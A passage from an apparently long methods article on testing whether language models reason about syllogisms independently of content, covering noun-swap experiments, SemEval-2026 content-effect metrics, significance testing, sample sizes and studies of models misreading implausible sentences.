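Thinking step by step made GPT-3.5 worse at the easy, default versions of the problems. Wu and colleagues saw similar drops elsewhere, for example when PaLM-2 added numbers in base ten, and they offer two explanations. A model prompted to think step by step may treat a simple question as a hard one and make a mistake by overcomplicating it. Or the model may have memorized answers without being able to derive them, so it goes wrong when it has to write out the derivation. The second explanation would fit GPT-3.5's logic scores. On the default problems, it could often have been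 right just by saying whether the conclusion was true, and writing out the steps may have drawn it away from that shortcut. This is a guess, because the team did not publish an analysis of GPT-3.5's errors on this task.

PaLM-2's comprehension score is hard to interpret. It picked the swapped premise only 70.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. If each failure meant that PaLM-2 had misunderstood the premise, and the failures were spread randomly, roughly three-quarters of the swapped problems would have contained at least one misunderstood premise. Yet PaLM-2 got 74.1% of those problems right with step-by-step prompting. It seems more likely that the check itself was difficult for PaLM-2, perhaps because of the forced choice between (a) and (b). Its gap of 15 to 17 points is similar to GPT-4's, but it is weaker evidence because it is unclear how much of the gap comes from misread premises.

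### Why Claude's row means little

Without step-by-step prompting, Claude v1.3 has the smallest gap in the table, at 11 points, but this doesn't show that it depended less on familiar content than GPT-4 did.

Claude got 13 swapped problems right without step-by-step prompting and 14 with it, about half of what guessing would produce. A model that is merely bad at logic should do about as well as guessing, so a score this low means that Claude favored the wrong labels or gave answers that didn't count. Its score of 22 on the default versions is also strange, because answering from a few ordinary facts and ignoring the premises would have worked well there. On the comprehension check, it got 171 out of 310 right, while guessing would get about 155.

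Claude's low score could have several causes. It may have applied the instruction to assume no world knowledge so strictly that it answered "neither" to nearly everything, which would score badly if few of the 81 problems have that label. It may also have often failed to finish with one of the three labels. Wu and colleagues do not report how often each model gave each answer, so the cause cannot be determined from the published scores. The problem affected the default and swapped versions alike, and subtracting one score from the other does not remove it. A model that scores only 27% on the default version also cannot drop much further on the swapped one.

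A tester who gets a row like this should read the model's replies before calculating a gap. A simple safeguard is to require a default score well above chance and a comprehension score near 100%. Only GPT-4 clearly meets both, though GPT-3.5 comes close.

### Turning headphones back into dogs

GPT-4's logic gap was small compared with its gaps on some of the other tasks. With step-by-step prompting, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. On judging chess openings, where random guessing would score 50%, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped places.

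Wu and colleagues suspect that the swapped logic problems may be easier than they look. In their example, a model has memorized a nine-premise problem about dogs, along with its answer. The tester replaces "dogs" with "headphones", so that the premises now describe headphones as the cutest creatures. The model could change every "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve the familiar problem. The team forbade a similar shortcut in the drawing task by telling the models not to use ready-made functions for rotating a picture. They found no good way to forbid this substitution in the logic task, and they give it as a possible reason why the swapped scores were generally high.

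Mapping the nouns back is not obviously cheating. It works only because changing the nouns consistently doesn't change the answer, so a model that does it is using a fact about logic. If the model then worked through the premises about dogs, it would have reasoned its way to the answer, if slightly indirectly. A person confused by a puzzle about headphones might do the same.

This shortcut could work because of how Wu and colleagues selected the problems. In all 81 default problems, GPT-4's belief about the conclusion already matches the label. A model could therefore change the nouns back, judge whether the restored conclusion is true in the real world, and give the right label without connecting any premises. Its default and swapped scores would then show no gap, despite almost no deduction. So the swapped score is better evidence of logical reasoning than the default score, but it is not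 conclusive.

How often a model could undo a swap depends on the replacement. Anyone who reads that corgis are reptiles will think of mammals, so that swap is easy to undo. Getting from headphones back to dogs is much harder, unless the model remembers the original problem or the rest of the text reveals the animal. Wu and colleagues did not test whether any of the models undid the swaps. One way to find out would be to compare easily undone swaps with harder ones on the same default problems. Checking the models' written steps for the original noun would also help, though a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

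### Reasoning and reciting together

Wu and colleagues write that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum", because models that did well under default conditions usually did well under unusual ones too, which suggests that both drew on some of the same skill. The logic scores fit this pattern. GPT-4 scored highest, followed by PaLM-2, GPT-3.5 and Claude, on both the default and swapped versions, with or without step-by-step prompting.

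The addition results show most clearly that GPT-4 mixed reasoning with reciting. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten, but from 56.5% to 8.9% in base eleven. If GPT-4 had only recited, we would not expect it to get any sums right in base eleven, and if it had only followed a general procedure, its accuracy should have fallen at a similar rate in both bases. Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base ten as a sign of memorized answers.

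One objection is that these results are trivial, because models naturally do better under the default conditions, which they see far more often in training. Wu and colleagues accept that the default conditions are probably the most common, but reply that an ideal learner would learn the general idea of addition and apply it under other conditions, much as physicists use mathematics to predict what would happen in a universe unlike ours. The objection is weaker for logic than for addition. A model may have seen little arithmetic in base eleven, but an argument with swapped nouns has the same form as the original, so practice with one should help with the other.

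The remark about a continuum comes from the long preprint. Wu and colleagues left it out of the shorter version they published in 2024 at NAACL, a major conference on language technology. That version keeps the comparison between default and unusual conditions but moves the regression to an appendix.

### Using the set today

When the paper came out, the team withheld the models' replies to the logic problems because the corrected FOLIO was not public. They have since put the data for the logic experiments on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and the paper's GitHub repository has instructions for using it. The Yale NLP Lab has also released FOLIO on Hugging Face.

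Anyone who uses the 81 pairs should first count how many have each label, since Wu and colleagues do not report this in the paper. The counts show what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would also reveal the kind of problem that may have ruined Claude's scores.

The selection rule also needs updating. It depends on the answers one version of GPT-4 gave in 2023, and a newer model may answer differently for some of the premises and conclusions. The tester can ask the new model the original question, whether each default premise and conclusion is true, false or uncertain, and report results separately for the problems where its answers still match GPT-4's. This takes a few hundred short prompts. The check matters because the argument that the default score requires almost no logical reasoning holds only for a model whose answers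 match GPT-4's.

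## Asking the question and measuring the gap

Even with sound pairs, how a tester asks the questions or counts the answers can create a gap unrelated to content or hide one that content causes. The number of pairs also limits how small a gap the test can detect. The 81 pairs from 2023 are enough to establish a gap as large as GPT-4's, but a newer model could have a gap of a few points that 81 pairs would almost never reveal.

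### Wording the question

The prompt should tell the model to set aside what it knows about the world. Otherwise, a model that rejects "all corgis are plants" may have judged whether the conclusion is true rather than whether it follows from the premises. The prompt in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) defines a valid argument as one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and tells the model to ignore whether the premises are true in the real world.

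The instruction can also change the correct answer. If a problem never states that Harry is a person, a model that follows the instruction literally should not assume he is, and a label that relies on that assumption becomes wrong. The traditional assumption that every category has members can also affect the answer. Akinfaderin and Diallo searched 960 syllogisms and found seven whose validity depended on this assumption, all labeled valid. A test that includes such problems should state the assumption in the prompt, or a model could lose points for using modern logic.

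The answer labels can also be ambiguous. Poddar and colleagues asked models to reply "correct" or "incorrect", and Akinfaderin and Diallo asked for "true" or "false" in one of their prompts. Both teams explained in these prompts that the question was about validity, but the same words could also describe the conclusion itself. If a model judged the conclusion instead of the argument's validity, its mistakes would look like belief bias. "Valid" and "invalid" are safer, as are the three labels that Wu and colleagues used.

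If "valid" and "invalid" are the only options, a model can correctly reject an invalid argument just because the conclusion is unbelievable. For example, the argument that mice are insects because both need oxygen is invalid, and a model that relies on its knowledge of mice will label it correctly. If the model has three options, including "necessarily false" and "neither", it will choose "necessarily false", which is wrong because the answer is "neither". With a third option, guessing also scores 33% on average instead of 50%. The advantage of two options is that the results fall into four groups by validity and believability, which most measures of belief bias require.

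Worked examples in the prompt can distort the measured gap. One of Akinfaderin and Diallo's examples presents a valid argument about unicorns, with a comment that the chain holds "regardless of real-world truth". That is reasonable in a contest, where the aim is a high score, but a gap measured this way describes a model that has just been shown how to ignore content. Examples may not improve accuracy either. Poddar and colleagues found that adding four to the prompt lowered the average accuracy of 14 models from 82.7% to 79.1%.

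### Checking that the model took in each premise

A comprehension check shows whether a model failed to reason or misread a premise, for example by treating "all corgis are reptiles" as a typo. Each changed premise needs its own check, because misreading just one of four premises can lead to a wrong answer.

A low score on the checks, like PaLM-2's, can come from misread premises or from the format of the check. To find out which, the tester can run the same check on the default version, with the original premise in the prompt and the swapped one as the wrong option. Wu and colleagues did this for some other tasks but not for logic. In arithmetic, Claude passed every check in base ten but only 47.5% in base nine, so the format was not the problem there. The tester should also run each check with its two options in both orders, so that a model that always answers "(a)" scores exactly 50%.

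Checks on whether the model has read a premise correctly work best in separate prompts, because asking about a strange premise just before the main question would draw attention to that premise. However, a model may read a premise correctly in one prompt and misread it in the other. The tester should keep the results for each pair in order to recalculate the gap using only the pairs whose checks the model passed. Both versions of every other pair should be excluded, because dropping only the swapped versions would leave two different sets of problems.

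### Reasoning before the answer

A test should report direct answers and step-by-step answers separately. A tester who sees only direct answers cannot tell whether a model is unable to solve the swapped problems or only unable to solve them immediately. Step-by-step answers alone don't show how the model does when nobody asks for the steps. Many recent models blur this distinction because they reason at length before answering, even when the prompt asks for a single word. The tester should record the reasoning setting for these models and, if the system allows it, run the test with reasoning on and off.

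Most systems limit how much a model can write, and its reasoning counts toward that limit. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, allowed a small reasoning model 16,384 tokens, or pieces of words, and some of its replies were still unusable, usually because it had reached an output limit. If odd premises make a model reason for longer, it will hit the limit more often on the swapped versions, and the unfinished replies will look like a gap in reasoning ability. Limits were tighter in 2023, when Wu and colleagues left PaLM-2 out of one programming task because its maximum of 1,024 tokens cut off most of its replies.

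More than one budget is worth trying. Wu and colleagues suspect that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when they have little time, but not necessarily when they have plenty. A gap that disappears as the budget grows would suggest that a model can solve the swapped problems but needs longer to do it.

### Asking more than once

Models can give different answers to the same prompt. If a tester asks each question once, some of the differences between the default and swapped answers will be random. The simplest way to measure this randomness is to run the default versions twice. If 3% of the answers change between two identical runs and 4% change after the swap, the swap has had very little effect.

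Setting the temperature to zero, as Wu and colleagues did, removes most of this variation but not always all of it. Poddar and colleagues also tried higher temperatures, taking up to ten answers to each problem and using the majority. They stopped if the first five agreed, and counted ties as "invalid". That rule marks a model correct whenever its answers split evenly on an invalid problem, so it would be better to count ties separately.

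A majority vote can also hide a decline in accuracy. A model that is right nine times out of ten on the default version and six times out of ten on the swapped one gets full credit for both. Reporting the share of correct samples for each problem avoids this. But more samples do not make up for having few problems. Sampling ten answers to each of 81 problems measures the model's accuracy on those 81 more precisely, but not its accuracy on other problems.

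### Replies without a usable answer

Some replies contain no answer, and others contain one that a program misreads. Akinfaderin and Diallo's program looked for a phrase such as "ANSWER: true". If it found none, it tried other rules, the last of which took the final "true", "false", "valid" or "invalid" in the reply as the answer. Under that last rule, a reply ending "so nobody could call this argument invalid" would count as "invalid". Replies with none of these words also counted as "invalid", so a model could score a point on an invalid problem without giving an answer.

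Unusable replies should have their own column for each version. Suppose a model fails to answer 2 of 100 default problems and 10 of 100 swapped ones, and gets 90% of the rest right in both versions. If the tester counts missing answers as wrong, the gap is about 7 points, but there is no gap among the answers the model gave. Both figures are worth reporting because the first is closer to what a user would experience and the second is closer to a measure of reasoning. Kartáč and colleagues reran the prompt when their model's output was unusable, which is fine as long as both versions get the same number of retries.

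### Problems the model may have seen

Published problems can end up in training data, which could widen or narrow the gap. A model that has memorized the answers to FOLIO but not to the swapped versions will have a larger gap than its reasoning alone would produce, while one that has memorized both may have no gap.

The remedy is to write new pairs and keep them private until the test is over. It also helps to run the published pairs. If a model does much better on the old swapped problems than on new ones of the same length and form, the old ones were probably in its training data. Putting new nouns into a published problem takes less work, but a model that has memorized the original may still recognize it from the remaining text.

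### Lost and gained pairs

For each pair, a model can be right on both versions, wrong on both, or right on only one. Call a pair *lost* if the model gets the default version right and the swapped version wrong, and *gained* if it is the other way around. With *n* pairs, *L* lost and *G* gained,

gap = 100 × (*L* − *G*) / *n*

The answer-change rate is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives different answers to the two versions:

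answer-change rate = 100 × (number of pairs with different answers) / *n*

Both versions have the same correct answer, so the model's answer changes in every lost or gained pair. With three options, it can also change from one wrong answer to another.

The accuracy gap can be zero even when every answer changes. For example, a test might have 50 valid and 50 invalid arguments, all with believable conclusions in the default version and unbelievable ones in the swapped version. A model that judges only by believability will answer "valid" to all 100 default problems and "invalid" to all 100 swapped ones. It gets 50 right on each version, so the gap is 0 and the answer-change rate is 100%.

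Poddar and colleagues found a milder effect when they compared direct and step-by-step prompting. Of 6,720 answers, 389 were right only with direct prompting and 374 only with step-by-step prompting. Accuracy differed by just 0.2 percentage points, although 763 results (11%) changed.

A low answer-change rate does not prove good reasoning either. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model in the same study, gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense-word versions of a problem 92.1% of the time, mainly because it labeled nearly every argument incorrect. Its accuracy was only 59.2%, and it identified just 16.2% of the valid arguments.

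### Accuracy by validity and believability

The tester can catch a habit like that by reporting accuracy separately for valid-believable (VB), valid-unbelievable (VU), invalid-believable (IB) and invalid-unbelievable (IU) problems. Poddar and colleagues measure belief bias as accuracy on all the congruent problems (VB and IU) minus accuracy on all the incongruent ones (VU and IB). This works well if the four groups are the same size, but their published totals imply 18 VB, 58 VU, 20 IB and 64 IU problems. The groups are uneven largely because half of the 160 problems used invented words, and the researchers classed the conclusions of those problems as unbelievable.

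A responder that answered "incorrect" to every problem would therefore get 64 of the 82 congruent problems right and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones. Its measured belief bias would be 52 points, even though its answers didn't depend on content. Llama 3.2 3B's belief bias of 46.9 points, the largest in the study, may be mostly due to this kind of response bias.

Giving the four groups equal weight solves the problem:

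belief bias = ½ × [(VB − VU) + (IU − IB)]

Here each abbreviation stands for the accuracy in that group. The formula gives 0 for a responder that always answers "invalid" and 100 for one that judges only by believability. For the students in the first experiment of 1983, it gives 65.

### Whether GPT-4's gap could be chance

When reasoning step by step on Wu and colleagues' 81 pairs of problems, GPT-4 answered 80 correctly with the original nouns and 67 with the swapped ones. It missed only one original problem, so the swap either made 13 right answers wrong and corrected none, or made 14 wrong and corrected one.

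McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the lost and gained pairs. If swapping the nouns made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, in either direction:

- For 13 losses and no gains, *p* = 2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.0002.
- For 14 losses and one gain, *p* = 2 × (1 + 15) × (1/2)¹⁵ ≈ 0.001. The 1 counts the single way to get no gains in 15 tosses, and the 15 counts the ways to get one.

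Chance is a poor explanation in both cases. The size of the gap is less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 24 points. The test doesn't explain why GPT-4 lost those pairs, and it cannot correct for how Wu and colleagues selected them.

Totals alone are often much less informative than this. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-3.5 solved 53 default and 34 swapped problems. It could have lost 19 pairs and gained none, or lost 47 and gained 28, so the *p*-value could be anywhere from about 0.000004 to 0.04. Publishing the result for each pair would let readers calculate the exact value.

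### How many pairs a small gap needs

In a set of 81 pairs, the gap must be at least six pairs, or 7.4 points, to be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Five losses and no gains give *p* = 0.06, while six losses and no gains give *p* = 0.03.

A strong recent model might have a gap of 2 points, with 3% of pairs lost and 1% gained. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a tester needs roughly

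*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

pairs, where *g* is the gap as a proportion (0.02) and *d* is the share of pairs that are either lost or gained (0.04). This comes to about 780. With 81 pairs, the chance of detecting the gap would be about 2%.

The number depends heavily on how many gains accompany the losses:

| Gap | Pairs lost or gained | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% | 390 |
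| 2 points | 4% | 780 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,960 |
| 5 points | 10% | 310 |
| 10 points | 20% | 155 |

Random changes in a model's answers add both losses and gains, so reducing them with repeated sampling can considerably lower the number of pairs a test needs. Most testers would use templates rather than write 780 pairs by hand. But if the pairs come from only ten templates, the model will tend to get pairs from the same template right or wrong together, and the formula will underestimate how many pairs are needed because it treats them as independent.

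### The SemEval-2026 content effect

SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language technology, ran a task in 2026 on judging syllogisms regardless of their content. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is believable, but the argument is invalid. The 960 training problems were all in English and split almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and believability. The task had four subtasks. The first, with 191 test problems, was to judge validity in English, and the second added irrelevant premises. The other two repeated these in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

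The organizers compare groups of problems instead of pairs. They define two differences, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

- intra-plausibility effect = ½ × (|VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)
- cross-plausibility effect = ½ × (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU|)

The total content effect is the average of the two. (Kartáč and colleagues give the two halves each other's names, which does not affect the total.) The score is then

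score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

with accuracy and content effect both on a scale from 0 to 100. A system with no content effect gets a score equal to its accuracy. For the subtasks with irrelevant premises, the top line is the average of accuracy and a measure of how well the system picked out the relevant ones.

The formula reproduces a published score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report an accuracy of 96.34%, a content effect of 2.15 and a score of 44.86. The natural logarithm of 3.15 (1 plus the content effect) is 1.147, and 96.34 divided by 2.147 (1 plus that logarithm) is 44.9.

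The name "content effect" is misleading, because the intra-plausibility half measures a preference for one answer over the other. A responder that always answers "invalid" ignores content completely, but it has an intra-plausibility effect of 100. Its cross-plausibility effect is 0, so its total is 50 and its score is 10.1. A responder that judges only by believability gets a similar score of 8.9.

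This happened when Akinfaderin and Diallo let a theorem prover make all the decisions. Their system got about 52% of the valid arguments and 98% of the invalid ones right, because mistakes in translating the arguments into logic made many valid ones look invalid. Believability changed its accuracy by only a few points, but its reported content effect was 26.28.

### The price of one mistake

Kartáč and colleagues argue that the metric punishes good systems for random errors. Absolute differences cannot cancel out, so even a model that is equally accurate on all four groups will usually show some content effect. If its true accuracy is *a* and each group has *N* problems, the difference between two measured group accuracies varies around zero with a standard deviation of 100√(2*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*). The average size of that difference, and therefore the average content effect, is about

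200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

An unbiased model with 98% accuracy and 48 problems per group would show a content effect of 2.3 by chance, which cuts its score to about 45. The team simulated many such models and compared them with the real entries in the first subtask. Only four entries had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce. The others may still have belief bias that 191 problems are too few to reveal.

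The same formula gives reason to doubt comparisons between prompts. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that adding written reasoning to the worked examples raised one model's content effect on 200 problems from 3.83 to 10.11, while its accuracy stayed near 88%. An unbiased model with that accuracy would have an average content effect of about 5, so some of the increase may be noise.

In the starkest case, from Li and colleagues' paper, a commercial model got one problem wrong and scored 57.68, with an accuracy of 99.48% and a content effect of 1.06. When they corrected that answer, the score rose to 100. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also report a perfect score in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. The 42-point difference between that score and 57.68 could come from one syllogism, so it isn't necessarily a sign of much better reasoning.

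An extra mistake can even raise a system's score. On a test with four groups of 48 problems, a system that makes two mistakes in each of three groups and one in the fourth scores 56. If it made a second mistake in the fourth group, its accuracy would be the same in all four and its score would rise to 96.

Kartáč and colleagues came 19th out of 35 in the first subtask, so they had some reason to dislike the metric. However, anyone can check their calculations. They resampled the test problems and got a 95% interval of 27 to 43 for their own system's score. The organizers do not seem to have published a reply.

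Such a steep penalty also gives a lot of weight to questionable labels. One of the training problems has the premise "It is not true that any flower is a plant". Kartáč and colleagues' system interpreted this as "not every flower is a plant", but the label is based on the reading that no flower is a plant. The team attributes six of the system's ten errors on the test set to differences between traditional and modern logic, including disagreements like this one.

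## Working out what causes a gap

Suppose a model gets 96% of the default problems right but only 74% of the swapped versions, and chance cannot explain the difference. The 22-point gap could have several causes. The model may have treated "all corgis are reptiles" as a typing mistake, which is a problem with reading. Or it may have read the premise correctly but still answered from real-world facts about dogs, which is a problem with logic, or at least with putting logic first. Either problem could produce the same gap, so the tester needs more comparisons to identify the cause.

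### Seven explanations for one drop

Take the valid argument that all corgis are reptiles, all reptiles are plants, and so all corgis are plants. A model might wrongly answer that the conclusion does not follow because:

- It judges the conclusion by its truth. Corgis are not plants, so it would give the same answer whatever the premises were.
- It objects to the premises. It treats "all corgis are reptiles" as an error that spoils the argument, which confuses validity with soundness.
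- Its knowledge interferes. It can work out what follows, but what it knows about corgis sometimes tips it toward the wrong answer.
- It had memorized the default problem. It does not recognize the swapped version and cannot solve it from scratch.
- It misreads a premise. It takes "reptiles" in the first premise as a slip for "mammals", and nothing then connects corgis with plants.
- The wording is hard to process. Odd combinations of words are difficult to keep track of, whether or not anyone believes them.
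- The label is wrong. The swap changed the correct answer, and the model is right.

More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Comparisons that separate them

Replacing the nouns with other sensible ones tests for memorization. "All salmon are fish, all fish are animals, so all salmon are animals" has the same form as the original corgi argument and is just as believable. A model that understood the original should do equally well on the salmon version, while a model that had only memorized the original should do worse.

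If accuracy drops when only the middle noun changes, disbelief in the conclusion cannot be the cause. Invalid arguments with true premises and believable conclusions, like the earlier one about roses, test whether belief in the conclusion affects the model's answer. These arguments contain nothing odd, so a model that fails them is probably accepting the conclusion because it is true.

Invented words and letters both remove belief altogether. If a model does badly with "wugs" and "daxes" but well with A and B, it probably has trouble with strange words rather than with the lack of familiar content. The tester can also ask the model to restate the premises.

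For each explanation, the table shows the pattern we would expect if it were the only cause of the gap. Except in the last column, each entry compares accuracy with accuracy on valid default problems.

| Explanation | New sensible nouns | Middle noun swapped | End nouns swapped | Invented words | Invalid, believable conclusion | Restating premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the conclusion by its truth | Same | Same | Near zero | Near chance | Near zero | Accurate |
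| Objects to false premises | Same | Lower | Lower | Same | Same | Accurate |
| Knowledge interferes | Same | Same | Lower | Same | Lower | Accurate |
| Memorized the default problem | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower | High only if memorized | Accurate |
| Misreads odd premises | Same | Often lower | Lower | Same | Same | Inaccurate |
| Wording is hard to process | Same | Lower | Lower | Lower | Same | Mostly accurate |
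| Label is wrong | Same | Lower on mislabeled problems | Lower on mislabeled problems | Same | Same | Accurate |

The entry for misreading is "often lower" because the effect depends on whether the model misreads every instance of the swapped noun. In "all corgis are teapots, all teapots are animals", a model that reads both "teapots" as "mammals" restores the original argument and will answer correctly. If it misreads only one, the premises no longer link corgis to animals.

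Problems with invented words need to include invalid arguments. Lampinen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and DeepMind's Chinchilla tended to call arguments with invented words valid whether or not they were. If every argument in the test were valid, a model with this bias would score highly even if it reasoned poorly.

Difficulty is the hardest thing to control for. Wu and colleagues concede that addition in base eleven may simply be harder than in base ten because it has one more digit, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Likewise, "all wugs are daxes" may simply be harder to reason about than a sentence with familiar nouns. The invented-word score gives only a rough limit on how much strange wording lowers a model's score.

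### A worked example

Here are invented scores for a model that has to answer "valid" or "invalid", with 100 problems behind each percentage.

| Version | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Original nouns, believable conclusion | 96 | 70 |
| New sensible nouns, believable conclusion | 95 | 71 |
| Middle noun swapped, believable conclusion | 93 | 70 |
| End nouns swapped, unbelievable conclusion | 74 | 97 |
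| Invented words | 92 | 91 |
| Letters | 94 | 93 |

The model also restates 97% of the swapped premises correctly.

On valid arguments, swapping the end nouns lowers the score by 22 points. Memorization explains very little of this drop, because swapping in new sensible nouns lowers the score by only one point. False premises account for at most three points, judging by the middle-noun swap, and strange wording accounts for about four, judging by the invented words. Misreading could account for up to six more, because each problem has two premises and the failure rate is 3% per premise. Even if none of these losses overlapped, they would add up to only 14 of the 22 points.

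They also don't explain the 70% score on invalid arguments with the original nouns, where nothing is odd or open to misreading. Wrong labels could explain that score only if about a quarter of those problems were mislabeled, and a second reader would notice that many errors.

The remaining possible cause is the believability of the conclusion. The model's answers cannot depend on believability alone, because it would then score close to zero on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, where it scored 74%, and on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where it scored 70%.

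A simple calculation shows how much believability might matter. Suppose the model answers from belief on a share *s* of the problems and reasons about the rest with accuracy *a*. Belief gives the right answer on every congruent problem and the wrong answer on every incongruent one, so

accuracy on congruent problems = *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*

accuracy on incongruent problems = (1 − *s*)*a*

The difference between the two averages is *s*. In the example, the averages are 96.5% and 72%, so *s* is 24.5%, and *a* is 72 / 75.5, or about 95%. The model behaves as if it ignored the premises about a quarter of the time and reasoned well otherwise. The belief-bias formula given earlier also gives 24.5, so its result can be read as *s*.

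The scores fit another explanation equally well, which is that the model might work through every problem but belief sometimes changes its answer. Under either explanation the model can do the inference, since it scored 91% and 92% with invented words. The tester could learn more by having it write out its steps. If its accuracy on the incongruent problems then rose from 72% to about 95%, the errors would probably have come from answering too quickly, not from an inability to follow the argument.

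A tester who pooled valid and invalid arguments would have missed this. The pooled average rises from 83% with the original nouns to 85.5% after the end nouns change, so the swap would seem to have helped.

### Do models misread odd sentences?

The misreading explanation is worth examining because two recent studies found that models misread implausible sentences, at least under some conditions. Both studies tested whether models could tell who did what in a sentence, and neither used logic problems.

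Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". They wrote 360 of these, each with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences were plausible and half were implausible. To make the implausible ones, they gave each noun the typical actions of another, so that mailmen prescribe medicine and doctors deliver mail. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with versions of all three that reason before answering.

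The table shows Claude's accuracy on the easiest questions, such as "What did the dog do?" and "Who startled the dog?"

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Implausibility lowered Claude's accuracy by about four points on sentences with one nested clause and by 38 points on sentences with six. Reasoning before answering removed nearly all of that difference. On somewhat harder questions about six-clause sentences, however, Claude had almost no gap without reasoning (56% and 57%) but a 13-point gap with it (84% and 71%).

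The effect also depended on the type of question. For the three models without reasoning, average accuracy on questions about what someone did fell from 78.8% to 51.2% when the sentences were implausible. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, it rose slightly, from 14.8% to 20.4%. Madhusudan and colleagues also report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude across all levels and question types. This is hard to reconcile with their more detailed results, where the gaps on medium and hard questions are mostly close to zero, unless large gaps in opposite directions canceled out. The figures for individual question types are therefore safer to use.

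Some of the models' written reasoning shows that they misread the sentence. When Gemini had to decide whether a bicycle "orbited" or "cycled around" something, it chose "cycled around" because that made more sense for a bicycle, although the grammar required "orbited". In another case, it did not name the teacher as the person who read a mailman his rights, although the sentence said so. DeepSeek answered that question correctly but wrote 3,498 tokens first, compared with Claude's 601.

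However, some of the gap may come from difficult wording, because the plausible and implausible sentences use different words. One plausible sentence is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", and an implausible one is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". The second ends in a more confusing string of verbs, and would probably be harder to follow even if the events it describes were plausible.

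In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) avoided much of this problem by rearranging the same words. For example, they paired the plausible "The bartender blended the cocktail" with the implausible "The cocktail blended the bartender". Each began a longer sentence, which was followed by a yes-or-no question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" There were 2,560 sentence-question pairs.

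The experiment tested seven models under three conditions. In the first, the model just read the sentence. In the second, the sentence had an addition problem scattered among its words ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the ="), which the model was supposed to ignore. In the third, the model had to solve the addition problem as well as answer the question.

Implausibility lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini more when they had to do the arithmetic than when they could ignore it. The text was equally cluttered in both conditions, so clutter alone cannot explain the difference. The effect was small for o3-mini and o4-mini, which still answered almost everything correctly. The other four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, generally did worse when the text included numbers, and having to add the numbers caused no clear further loss.

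GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made most of their mistakes on sentences that make sense without the small words. For example, "The chef sent the friend to the gift" becomes "chef send friend gift", which suggests an ordinary event. GPT-4o also had trouble with passive sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", probably for the same reason.

Emura and Sugawara ran the same test on people, keeping the results of 14 of the 33 they recruited. Implausibility lowered these people's accuracy by 2.5 points when they only read, 3.5 when they ignored the arithmetic and 6.4 when they did the arithmetic. The group was too small for a statistical test.

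This study shows that a model can read an odd sentence correctly in isolation but misread it while also doing arithmetic. It doesn't show how often models misread odd sentences in general, because the researchers left out sentence types that a model already had trouble with when it had no other task. Deduction may have the same effect as arithmetic. If so, a model could pass a separate comprehension check on "all corgis are reptiles" and still misread that premise while combining it with seven others. The tester can look for this by asking the model to restate the premises after it has answered.

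Most premises in a noun-swap test are much simpler than these sentences. Claude lost only four points on sentences with one nested clause, and "all corgis are reptiles" has none. Misreading is a bigger worry for long FOLIO premises and for swaps that reverse the order of the categories, which can lead to the same mistake as the cocktail sentence.

### Does a gap mean that the model cannot reason?

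A gap cannot show that a model does not reason, because it cannot show that logic made no difference to the model's answers.

Better evidence comes from comparing how the model treats valid and invalid arguments whose conclusions are equally believable. In the worked example, it accepted 74% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and only 3% of the invalid ones. Believability cannot explain this 71-point difference, because the conclusions in both sets were equally absurd. GPT-4's score on the swapped problems of 2023 is similar evidence, since it was well above chance.

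Some models come much closer to ignoring logic. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the published version of their 2022 paper, wrote 12 sets of four syllogisms. Each set used the same three categories, for example reptiles, animals and flowers, to make one argument for every combination of validity and believability. The statistical appendix of the preprint implies the following scores for three of the models:

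| Model | Right when belief agrees with logic (of 48) | Right when they conflict (of 48) | Total (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 36 (75%) | 21 (44%) | 57 |
| PaLM 2-M | 41 (85%) | 13 (27%) | 54 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 44 (92%) | 24 (50%) | 68 |

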